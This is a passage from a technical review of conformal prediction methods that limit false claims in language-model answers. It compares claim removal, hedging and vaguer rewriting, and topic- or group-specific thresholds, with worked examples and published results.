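| Empirical factuality | Answers with no false claim, counting empty ones | 94% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 60% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers with no false claim | 90% |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to settle the question | 40% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient | 50% |

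The system easily meets a 10% limit on the any-error rate, but its filtered answers give enough information to answer half as many questions as the model's unfiltered answers do. Conditional sufficient correctness separates information lost to the filter from information the model never gave, by counting only the questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient.

Chen and colleagues report that the conditional measure always matched or exceeded the unconditional one. This must be true because both have the same numerator and the conditional measure's denominator is never larger. The gap was wider on mathematics and Natural Questions than on biographies, which means that more of the failures on the first two came from the model's original answers.

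The experiments tested the filter on 601 biographies and about a thousand questions each from MATH and Natural Questions, always giving the model a reference text. The biggest gains in usefulness came before any filtering. For biographies of little-known people, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, gave sufficient answers about as often as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when all three had the person's Wikipedia page. Filtering could only lower that rate. At strict targets, every detector tested removed most of the true claims along with the false ones and left many answers empty.

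### Which detectors keep more text

The guarantee holds with any detector, but a better one keeps more true claims. Chen and colleagues compared 16 ways of asking a language model for its confidence. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no. That makes sense, because a single yes or no gives only two scores, so the filter can do little except show all the claims, only those marked "yes", or none. Averaging five replies also helped. Asking the model to reason first, or to highlight the relevant evidence, did not reliably help. Giving the scoring model the reference text increased both the number of true claims kept and the share of non-empty answers, especially at strict targets.

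Larger scoring models were not reliably better, so choosing a bigger one may not leave more text in the answer. Larger models did better within the Llama 3 family, but size made no consistent difference within SmolLM2, a family of very small models, and larger Qwen3 models often did worse. At α = 0.05, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preserved sufficient answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter one on all three collections. Perhaps the larger models hold more knowledge but don't spread their scores in a way that ranks claims better.

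The small inference models did at least as well as the language models on biographies, and the best of them compared each claim with the whole reference document. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, although accuracy was similar. Checking a step in a calculation against the reference material often requires some working out, which a small inference model can't do.

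The hundredfold saving in computation that Chen and colleagues report depends on which language model is used for comparison. Their estimates for a single pass work out to about 29 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, 67 times less than Qwen3-8B and 300 times less than DeepSeek-R1. Averaging five replies from the language model could make these savings up to five times larger.

### Guarantees met with empty answers

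The main objection to claim removal, raised earlier, is that a filter can meet its target by returning empty answers. The most recent evidence comes from Rehman and Yeh's tests of GPT-6 Luna, which also covered HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from more than one page. The results below are for a 5% limit on the any-error rate.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
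| Answers with any text left | 36.5% | 17.2% | 51.2% |
| Claims kept | 23.6% | 10.7% | 43.2% |
| Answers with an unsupported claim, no filter | 18.6% | 34.7% | 14.7% |
| Non-empty answers with an unsupported claim, after filtering | 4.8% | 10.9% | 4.4% |

The last row makes the filter look slightly better than it is, because it weights 100 random splits of the data equally, and splits that show many answers also tend to show more wrong ones. By the ranking argument, a threshold set on 30 answers at this limit should let an error through in 1/31, or 3.2%, of all answers. Dividing by the share of non-empty answers gives error rates of roughly 9%, 19% and 6% among the answers a user would see. These rates are still about half the unfiltered rate on each collection, so the filter did more than delete answers at random, but it removed between half and five-sixths of the answers.

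Some of this loss comes from the experiment's small calibration set. With 30 calibration answers and a 5% limit, k is 30, so the single highest-scoring false claim in all 30 answers sets the threshold. At the next looser setting, k is 29, the expected any-error rate is 6.5%, and the share of non-empty HotpotQA answers rises from 36.5% to 67.3%. With a few thousand labels, the system could aim at exactly 5%, and the share would presumably fall between those two figures.

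The detector was also weak. For each retrieved passage, it multiplied the passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, then took the highest product as the claim's score. This score measures whether a claim is on topic, so "Aldane was born in 1871" and "Aldane was born in 1874" would score almost the same against Aldane's biography. The weak detector can't be the whole explanation, however, because Chen and colleagues used much better detectors and still found that few claims survived at strict targets.

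Mohri and Hashimoto anticipated the objection that their filter simply abstained on hard questions, noting that it removed a varying part of each answer. This reply is good for biographies but weaker for short answers. In the TriviaQA test with a 10% limit, 74.4% of answers had some text left and 69.7% of claims survived, so a non-empty answer kept about 94% of its claims on average. The filter was therefore mostly keeping or removing whole answers on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, by the same calculation, a non-empty answer kept about 70% of its claims.

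#### Better scores

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, agree that existing methods "remove too many claims to be practically useful". They attribute this to scores that are only weakly related to the truth. One of their remedies is to learn a better score by combining four detectors and adjusting the weights by gradient descent to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. On medical questions from MedLFQA with α = 0.10, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so most claims were still removed.

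*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes how the filter uses the scores. A single threshold ignores how many doubtful claims an answer contains. With a threshold of 0.92, an answer with 20 claims scored 0.95 keeps all of them, although the chance of at least one error is 64% if the errors are independent. The same threshold removes the only claim from an answer if that claim scores 0.91.

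The method sorts the claims from highest to lowest score and computes a running product of the scores. For Aldane's biography, the running products are 0.97, 0.89, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.17. The filter shows claims as long as the product stays at or above a cut-off. If the scores are true probabilities and errors are independent, the product is the probability that everything shown so far is true. With a cut-off of 0.90, the filter keeps two claims from the 20-claim answer and the only claim from the one-claim answer.

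In practice the scores are imperfect and errors are not independent, so Noh and colleagues set the cut-off by ranking calibration answers, as before. Each answer's number is now the product at which its first false claim would be included, which is 0.72 for the Aldane answer. The limit on the any-error rate therefore holds even if the probabilities are wrong. They also average the judgements of several language models to get better scores. In their experiments the method kept substantially more claims than a single threshold did. A drawback is that long answers have to lose more claims, because they have more chances to be wrong.

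#### A weaker promise for each answer

Cherian and colleagues also tried fixing how much text to keep, at least 70% of the claims in most answers, and letting the guaranteed probability vary with the question. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote a short paragraph when asked how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. Filtering it with a guaranteed probability of 90% removed nearly all of the text, while lowering the probability to 63% kept nearly all of it.

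The stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies on 500 test answers, averaged over 100 splits. The method formally guarantees, for example, that among answers given a stated probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claim. Choosing α after seeing the answer broke the guarantee in the previous section, but here the calibration accounts for the changing α.

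Noh and colleagues object that a varying guarantee is unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed and low error rate. A 37% chance that a medical answer contains a false claim is too high for someone who will act on it unchecked. But for a reader who can check, an almost complete answer marked 63% likely to be free of false claims is probably more useful than an empty one that meets a 90% target.

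#### Leaving empty answers out of the count

A user can also ask for a limit on errors among non-empty answers only. This is a selective error rate in which showing at least one claim counts as answering. Learn then Test can control it by counting, at each threshold, only the calibration answers that still have text. A threshold that leaves no text can't pass the test, so deleting everything no longer meets the limit.

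This requires more labelled answers. To certify a 5% limit with 90% confidence, the system needs at least 45 non-empty calibration answers, even if none contains a false claim. If only a third of answers keep any text at that threshold, this means labelling about 135 answers, and more if any of the non-empty ones contains an error. Rehman and Yeh had 30 calibration answers in each split, too few to certify such a limit at any threshold.

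## Making a claim weaker instead of removing it

A filter that can only remove claims treats a slightly wrong claim the same as a made-up one. Aldane was born in 1874, so "Aldane was born in 1871" is false, and the filter has to delete it along with the made-up medal. "Aldane was born in the 1870s" would have been true, and few readers of a short biography would miss the exact year.

Hedging a claim means keeping it in a weaker form. The system can make the claim less specific, for example by giving the decade instead of the year, or it can keep the year and attach a probability, either as a number ("81% likely") or as a word ("probably"). With "the 1870s", the reader gets something to rely on but not the system's best guess. "Probably 1871" includes that guess but gives no indication of which other years are plausible if it is wrong.

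"Aldane was born in the 1870s" is false if she was born in 1869, so a labeller can mark it true or false, and the guarantees of the earlier sections apply to it unchanged. A probability such as "81% likely" can only be checked over many claims. It is wrong if, for example, claims marked 81% turn out to be true 60% of the time. Including such a hedge in an error rate requires a convention, such as counting "probably 1871" as false whenever 1871 is the wrong year.

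### Backing off to a larger set

Treating a text as the set of all fuller accounts that imply it also works for vaguer statements. Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate this with Abraham Lincoln, who was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose a model names a different Kentucky farm. The set then contains only births at that farm, so it excludes the true one. If the system backs off to "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the set includes every farm and town in the state, and "the United States" extends it to every place in the country. Each step enlarges the set, so it cannot lower the chance that the real birthplace is inside. To choose how far to back off, the system records how far it had to go on each calibration answer before the statement became true, then applies the usual ranking rule.

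This works neatly only if each version is weaker than the one before. A language model asked to be vaguer about Leeds might write "a mill town in Lancashire", which excludes Leeds because Leeds is in Yorkshire. The guarantee still holds when this happens because Mohri and Hashimoto record the earliest version that is true and is followed only by true versions. In their experiments, however, they weakened answers only by deleting claims, so an answer with a single claim could only be given in full or withheld.

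### Three choices for each claim

Chow's rule compares showing a claim with removing it, and a hedge adds a third option. Suppose a true assertion earns 1 point and a false one loses 9, a true hedge earns 0.5 and a false one loses 1, and silence earns 0. If the claim has probability p, and the hedge is right exactly when the claim is, the expected points are

assert: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

hedge: 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1.

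Hedging is better than saying nothing when p > 1/1.5, or 0.667. Asserting is better than hedging when 10p − 9 > 1.5p − 1, which gives p > 8/8.5, or 0.941.

| Claim | Probability | Points if asserted | Points if hedged | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldane was a botanist | 0.97 | +0.70 | +0.46 | Assert |
| Aldane was born in Leeds | 0.92 | +0.20 | +0.38 | Hedge |
| Aldane was born in 1871 | 0.81 | −0.90 | +0.22 | Hedge |
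| Aldane taught at the University of Edinburgh | 0.60 | −3.00 | −0.10 | Remove |
| Aldane won the Linnean Medal | 0.40 | −5.00 | −0.40 | Remove |

The total is about 1.3 points, against 0.9 when the system could only show or remove claims. Hedging helps because it halves the gain from a true claim but cuts the loss from a false one to a ninth. If hedging a false claim lost 4.5 points instead of 1, hedging would always score exactly half as much as asserting, and it would never be the best choice.

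Like Chow's rule, this rule assumes that the scores match real frequencies near the cut-offs. If a detector gives a score of 0.95 to claims that are true only 90% of the time, the system asserts them and earns an average of 0 points, when hedging would have earned 0.35.

It also assumes that the claim and the hedge have the same probability. That works for "probably", but a vaguer statement has its own probability q, which is at least as high as the original's and often much higher. "Aldane taught at a Scottish university" might have q = 0.75, which earns 1.5 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.125 points, so the system could say this instead of dropping the Edinburgh claim. Asserting the original now requires p > 0.8 + 0.15q. This cut-off is never above 0.95, so it hardly moves, but the detector has to score every vaguer version separately.

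None of this limits an error rate. A hedge can be worth showing even if it is wrong almost a third of the time.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

To write a vaguer statement that is likely to be true, a system needs to know which other answers are plausible. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, get the alternatives from the model itself. For each question, the method works as follows:

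1. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answers the question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o lists the distinct answers, and the system counts how often each one occurs.
3. Starting with the most common answer, GPT-4o adds similar ones until the set covers about 20 of the 100 samples, then 30, and so on up to 100.
4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a statement that fits the answers in the set and none of the others.

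Answers are added to the sets by similarity rather than frequency. If the model's most common date for Brexit is 2020, 2019 is added next, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. In the last step, the prompt presents the set as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored groups of answers that were factually wrong. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the statements widened from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine.

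The number of the 100 samples that a statement must cover, λ, sets how vague the statement is. Jiang and colleagues choose λ with Learn then Test instead of conformal risk control because GPT-4o's statement for a larger set does not always follow from its statement for a smaller one, so a higher λ could bring more errors. In a small manual check of 53 statements, 81% of the answers that fitted a statement were in its set, and 91% of the answers in a set fitted its statement.

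λ = 80 does not mean that a statement is 80% likely to be true. If Llama gives the same wrong answer all 100 times, there are no alternatives from which to build a vaguer one. A filter can always reach its target by showing nothing, but this method may have no λ that meets a strict limit.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, excluding yes-or-no questions, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. GPT-4o answers only 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly. On both sets, the measured accuracy stayed at or just above the guaranteed minimum, so the method made answers little vaguer than necessary. They also compared it with abstention, matching statements that covered a given percentage of the samples with a system that declined the same percentage of questions. On SimpleQA, the vaguer answers were correct far more often than the answers the abstaining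 system still gave. By answering less specifically, the small model was more accurate than GPT-4o.

That comparison favours vague answers, because the grading instructions give full credit to any true generalisation. One of their examples accepts "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how much new information the answers contained, using the probability of each statement given the question. The amount of new information fell steadily as λ rose. When they simply told Llama to make its answer vaguer, the answers lost most of their content quickly instead of gradually.

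Taking 100 samples and calling GPT-4o several times for every question is expensive. Jiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples to rewrite a claim in one step, at a confidence level set in the prompt, from a guess to certainty. They trained three rewriters, each with a different method, and tested them on claims from biographies. All three raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, while the untrained model did not reliably follow the requested confidence level. The error-rate guarantee does not cover biographies, though, because the calibration used short questions.

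### Weaker claims in long answers

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, compared making uncertain claims vaguer with removing them from long answers. When a claim scores below the threshold, the model writes several versions, each vaguer than the last, and states its confidence in each. The system shows the most specific version that passes, or nothing if none does.

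To measure what survives, they count how many people a claim could describe. If N people in the database Wikidata fit the claim, out of M people in total, its information is

I = 1 − log N / log M.

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, and "born in England" has a value of 0.28. Replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

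Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. They plotted the error rate against the share of information kept, and compared the areas under the curves. Making claims vaguer gave better results on this measure than removing them for every model on both sets, by 21% on average for biographies and 13% for LongFact. The largest improvement was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. Human and model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals.

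Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, used a three-way rule with different payoffs. A supported claim earns 1, a supported vaguer version earns 0.6, and an unsupported claim of either kind loses 1. Under these payoffs, the vaguer version is the better choice only when p < 0.8q. Adding "probably" leaves q equal to p, so it is never the better choice. They applied the rule to GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts.

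| Rule | Claims shown, of 11,705 | Share supported | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Show or remove | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Show, weaken or remove | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| The same, with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Weakening claims brings only a small gain over removing them. The published shares imply that the three-way rule kept about as many claims in full as the two-way rule and added roughly 260 in a vaguer form. GPT-5.4 made few unsupported claims, so there were few to save by weakening them. Goren and colleagues' older and smaller models made more mistakes, so weakening claims could help more.

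Huang and colleagues chose the two thresholds by maximising the score on a calibration set while keeping the upper confidence limit on the share of unsupported claims at or below 10%. They don't present this as a full guarantee, because they used the same data to choose among many pairs of thresholds. The 10% limit also can't have constrained the choice much, since only 7.7% of claims were unsupported when everything was shown.

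### Putting a probability into words

Research on stated probabilities developed separately, under the name of linguistic calibration. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The meaning of a word like "probably" therefore depends on how readers interpret it. For example, when readers of a text about Aldane give some birth year a probability of 80%, they should be right 80% of the time.

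They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how many paragraphs contained each claim. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader used Llama's text to forecast the answer to a TriviaQA question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer. That reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones, so overconfidence and excessive caution both lower the average reward.

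Readers made much better calibrated forecasts with this model than with a version of Llama trained only to be accurate, and their forecasts were about as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held on science and biomedical questions and on biographies, which were not in the training data. A hedged claim could still be wrong. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", but Byrne is South African. This kind of training brings the confidence a model expresses closer to how often its claims are true, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

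A later paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), tries to correct the wording after an answer is written. It represents a hedge as a spread of probabilities, because readers disagree about what it means. The method estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts the average probability using labelled answers, finds phrases with a similar average and spread, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar kinds of question, but the measurements used language models as the readers.

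A model's hedges are not a safe guide to whether its answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the meanings that people give to 115 expressions and used them to turn models' hedges into scores. The scores usually ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but GPT-4o's scores on school mathematics problems did worse than chance. The scores were better when the researchers used labelled answers to learn what each phrase meant when a given model used it.

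#### Hedging instead of abstaining

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that abstaining discards too many correct answers. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time, with well-calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they found in the literature on factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28%. They propose reserving "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, so that a model could offer its doubtful answers as guesses.

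The errors remain under the new definition. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a little under two-thirds of the withheld answers would have been correct. With the payoffs used for Aldane, hedging all of them would score slightly worse than withholding them, so the system would still have to withhold the answers least likely to be correct. Yona and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell good answers from bad when a model hedges everything equally.

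### How readers interpret "probably"

People disagree widely about what hedging words mean. According to a review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. They also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

Experts also disagree about what hedging words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, members of the public interpreted "likely" as anything from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less in an avalanche warning, and one put it at 8%. The two groups' averages matched well, but individuals varied so much that a system calibrated to the average reader could still mislead many of them.

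Language models can also interpret hedging words differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but put "possible" at 51% on average, compared with 37% for people.

Words can also change decisions even when the reader understands them correctly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that could win £2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. They told some people that a win was "likely" and others that its probability was 75%. For medium and high probabilities, people given words set lower prices, even when they later translated the words into the intended numbers. Readers might likewise rely too little on a hedged claim that is probably true.

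The opposite mistake is more dangerous here. Participants in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. Some readers may also overlook a hedge and take "probably 1871" as a plain assertion. The phrase then loses 0.9 points on average with those readers and earns 0.215 with the rest. If more than about 19% of readers overlook "probably", the system would do better to leave the year out.

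Printing the number beside the word should help, and Bodenberger and Thommes recommend numbers for this reason. Matching the wording to the model's measured confidence also helps. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), doing so substantially narrowed the gap between people's confidence in the answers and the answers' accuracy, but did not close it.

### Claims with no useful weaker form

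Making a false claim vaguer can make it true only if the original was close to the truth. Aldane's birth year is off by three, but the decade is right. The medal is invented, and "Aldane won a scientific award" may also be false. Answers to yes-or-no questions have no vaguer form. A drug dose does, but "between 5 and 500 milligrams" is no use to a nurse. In such cases the system can only state a probability or remove the claim.

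Other hedges are so weak that they can't be false. Jiang and colleagues' rewriter changed a claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals into a claim that the number was a positive integer. For the actor Tim Whitnall's date of birth, it wrote that no information was available, a new claim that could itself be wrong. Its hedge for the village of Kadegaon was better, replacing a named district with the Indian state of Maharashtra.

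Empty hedges meet any error limit, just as empty answers do, and a fixed payoff of 0.5 for every true hedge encourages them. "Aldane was born on some date" would earn 0.5 points with certainty, more than asserting her birthplace at 92%. One remedy is to pay a hedge according to the share w of the original information that it keeps, for example by Goren and colleagues' measure. If a false hedge still loses 1 point, hedging beats silence when

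wq − (1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/(1 + w).

Replacing "London" with "England" (w = 0.70) is then worthwhile if "England" is more than 59% likely to be correct. With w = 0.05, the hedge must be more than 95% likely, and even a certain one adds only 0.05 points to the score. With w = 0, the system gains nothing by showing the hedge.

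## Guarantees for particular topics and groups

A filter that lets a false claim through in 10% of answers may do much worse on some topics. Suppose that 80% of users' questions concern well-known subjects and 20% concern obscure ones, and that the text shown contains a false claim 5% of the time for well-known subjects and 30% of the time for obscure ones. The any-error rate is

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 10%,

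so the system meets a 10% target. But obscure subjects account for three-fifths of the errors, and somebody who asks only about obscure botanists gets an error in three answers out of ten.

The guarantees described so far are marginal, so they hold on average over all questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that a doctor's predictions can be right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as those patients are at most 5% of the total.

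A single threshold can let through too many errors on obscure subjects and fewer than allowed on well-known ones. This happens when the model makes more false claims about obscure subjects, or when the detector gives those false claims higher scores. Obscure subjects then need a higher threshold, while well-known subjects could have a lower one and keep more of their text.

### Why no filter can promise 10% for every question

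Ideally the any-error rate would be at most 10% for each question separately. Without further assumptions, no useful filter can guarantee this.

Suppose nobody has asked about Ruth Aldane before, so no calibration answer concerns her. Let s be the probability that the filter shows any text about her. Now imagine a second world in which everything the model writes about Aldane is false and all else is the same. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the filter still shows text with probability s, and in the second world that text always contains an error. A filter that keeps its promise in every possible world must therefore have s ≤ 10%. It has to return an empty answer at least 90% of the time, for Aldane and for every other new question. (Ignoring the scores and showing the full answer at random one time in ten would do equally well.)

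The published theorem concerns predictions of a number, such as a change in blood pressure. Barber and colleagues describe earlier work showing that a method with this guarantee for every input must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports that similar results hold for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input. Developers can avoid these limits by assuming something about the world, for instance that similar questions have similar error rates. They can also give a question that many users ask in the same words its own calibration set.

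Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could protect every group above a certain size without anyone naming the groups in advance. One way is to tighten the overall target. If at most 2% of all answers contain an error, then a group with 20% of the questions has an error rate of at most 2/20, or 10%. They proved that essentially no method does better for predicted ranges, because "every group" includes one made up of all the questions the system gets wrong, plus enough others to reach the minimum size. In their example, ensuring that ranges are right 95% of the time for every group of at least 10% of patients means using ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall.

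Useful guarantees therefore need a limited list of groups. The list can be long if there are enough labels. But Barber and colleagues showed that if the groups can separate almost any set of 2n + 2 questions in every possible way, where n is the number of labelled examples, a method again can't beat the strict overall target.

### A threshold for each group

The simplest solution is to divide the calibration answers by topic and apply the ranking rule within each topic. The usual proof then applies to each topic separately. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Noh and colleagues' multi-model filter also offers guarantees by group.

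The threshold for a small group is imprecise because it depends on few calibration answers. If 1.5% of 1,000 calibration biographies are about very obscure people, that group has 15 answers. For a 10% target, the ranking rule must then use the largest of the 15 numbers as the threshold, which gives an average any-error rate of 1/16, or 6.25%, and removes more text than the target requires. The rate also varies between calibration sets, and with independent draws it exceeds 10% for about one set in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). With fewer than nine answers, the system can't show any text about these people.

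A company can label extra answers from the small groups, because each group's threshold requires exchangeability only within that group. So the calibration set doesn't need the same mix of topics as the users' questions, which also helps when that mix changes, as a later section explains.

Guarantees are harder to provide when groups overlap. Aldane is a scientist, a woman and a little-known person, and these groups may have three different thresholds. Barber and colleagues give a method that, with a small correction, uses the strictest threshold among all the groups a case belongs to. This maintains the guarantee for each group but can remove far more claims than necessary. Treating every combination of attributes as a separate group avoids the overlap, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two attributes with four values and three with two values make 128 combinations, so 8,541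 labelled biographies would leave an average of 67 for each.

### Fitting the threshold to features of the question

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles overlapping groups by letting the threshold depend on chosen features of the question. The method uses quantile regression, which estimates the level that a given share of values fall below.

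As before, let V be the score of the highest-scoring false claim in a calibration answer. For a threshold t, define the loss

(1 − α)(V − t) if V ≥ t,

α(t − V) if V < t.

With α = 10%, the loss is 0.09 for a threshold that is 0.1 too low and 0.01 for one that is 0.1 too high. Raising t slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each answer with V above t and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each answer with V below t. These effects balance when 10% of the answers have V above t, so minimising the total loss gives the ordinary threshold, apart from the small correction for the new question.

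Now let the threshold be a sum, for example 0.80 for everyone, plus 0.06 for scientists and 0.09 for little-known people. Aldane's threshold is then 0.95. If we change only the adjustment for little-known people, the thresholds for all of them move together. At the minimum, therefore, 10% of the answers about little-known people have V above their thresholds. The same is true of scientists, even though some people belong to both groups. In symbols, for each feature f in the sum,

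Σ f(xᵢ) · [1{Vᵢ ≤ t(xᵢ)} − (1 − α)] = 0,

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if question i belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

To extend this balance from the calibration answers to a new answer, Gibbs and colleagues include it in the regression. Its V is unknown, so the method tries each possible value, refits the thresholds as if that value were correct, and uses the largest value that doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with it. The fit treats all n + 1 answers alike and the answers are exchangeable, so the balance extends to the new one. A shortcut avoids refitting for every value.

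The equation is exact only if no V falls exactly on its threshold, but a regression with K adjustable numbers typically passes through about K of the calibration answers. The guarantee for K groups, when scores vary continuously, is therefore

α − K/((n + 1) · P(G)) ≤ any-error rate in group G ≤ α,

where P(G) is the share of questions in the group. The upper limit always holds, so a shortage of labels costs text rather than safety. With 1,000 labels and two groups, a group with 20% of the questions has an error rate between 9% and 10%. With 20 groups, one of which has 5% of the questions, the formula allows that group's error rate to be up to 40 points below the target. It could then be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the filter might be removing almost everything. Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomised version that achieves the target exactly, on average over calibration sets.

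Ordinary quantile regression, which leaves out the new question, is simpler but less safe. In simulations, it missed the target noticeably even with just one feature for every 20 labelled examples. When there are as many features as examples, the method that includes the new question can fit any value for the new answer, so it has to withhold everything, consistent with the impossibility result.

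Besides groups, features can be quantities such as the length of the question or the number of people who read a Wikipedia page. The guarantee then covers averages weighted by any non-negative combination of the features.

### Obscure people and overlapping groups

Cherian and colleagues applied this method to language models by having GPT-3.5 write biographies of 8,516 people. They measured each person's fame by the number of views of their Wikipedia page in January 2023. They aimed for at most three false claims per biography because the available scores were too poor for a useful guarantee of none. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, biographies of obscure people missed this goal much more often than those of famous people. When the threshold varied with page views, the error rate stayed close to the target at all levels of fame. The filter kept more claims about famous people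 and fewer about obscure ones.

In that experiment, the threshold was a cubic function of page views, while the comparison used five ranges of views. The theorem doesn't guarantee the target within each range, so the good result there is an empirical finding.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied overlapping groups. Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote biographies of 8,541 people connected with Natural Questions. The study grouped these people by five attributes, including nationality, sex or gender, and the number of facts recorded about the person in Wikidata. It used the attributes singly and in pairs and left out rare combinations, which gave 77 groups. Standard conformal methods met their overall targets almost exactly, but in some tests the groups' error rates differed from the target by an average of up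 to 10 percentage points.

One remedy repeatedly finds the group furthest from the target, taking size into account, and resets the threshold for that group's members. Another adds group features to an ordinary quantile regression. With a 10% target, adding the features cut the average deviation for people with fewer than 25 recorded facts from 5.6 to 1.7 percentage points with Llama and from 6.6 to 1.2 with Mistral. The average deviation over all groups also fell, and the filters kept about as many claims as before. Some groups got worse, though. With Llama, repeated resetting raised the average deviation of the five groups it harmed most from about 2.3 points to 2.9.

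Group features improved the probabilities assigned to single claims even more. After a standard correction to one of Llama's scores, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the score and how often claims were true was about 1.5 points overall, but 24 points for claims about people from Europe or the Middle East with few recorded facts. Adding group features reduced the 24-point gap to 8 points.

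Neither remedy improved the groups' any-error rates on the 683 biographies. Liu and Wu suspect the sample was too small, which seems likely because they used 546 biographies for calibration, so a group with 5% of them had about 27.

#### Learning a score without neglecting a group

Higher thresholds for obscure subjects remove more text, so a better score is especially useful there. Cherian and colleagues trained their score for medical questions, described earlier, together with a feature-dependent threshold. Learning such a score is difficult because changing the weights of the four detectors also changes the threshold. Cherian and colleagues showed that the fitted threshold depends only on the few calibration answers that the regression passes through exactly, so the effect of a small change in the weights on the threshold can be calculated.

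Training a score for a single overall threshold can leave some groups with too many errors. In a simulation with very uneven noise, this older method sometimes produced shorter ranges, but they contained the true value far too rarely where the noise was greatest. Training with a threshold that depends on the features kept the error rate near the target throughout.

The medical guarantee depends on automatic labels. GPT-3.5 generated the answers and also labeled whether reference answers supported each claim. Language models had written many of those reference answers.

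### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

The methods so far require someone to choose the groups or features. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) instead uses the calibration data to learn how to divide inputs into groups that differ in uncertainty.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, use the wording of the prompt itself to predict a suitable threshold. An existing model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network makes the prediction from those numbers. The method divides every claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then sets a single cut-off by ranking a separate set of calibration answers. The marginal guarantee holds however poor the predictions are, but it does not apply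 to each topic separately.

The test covered eight topics, with 300 answers each. The table shows any-error rates for the open model Gemma 3 12B with a 20% target, averaged over 100 random splits.

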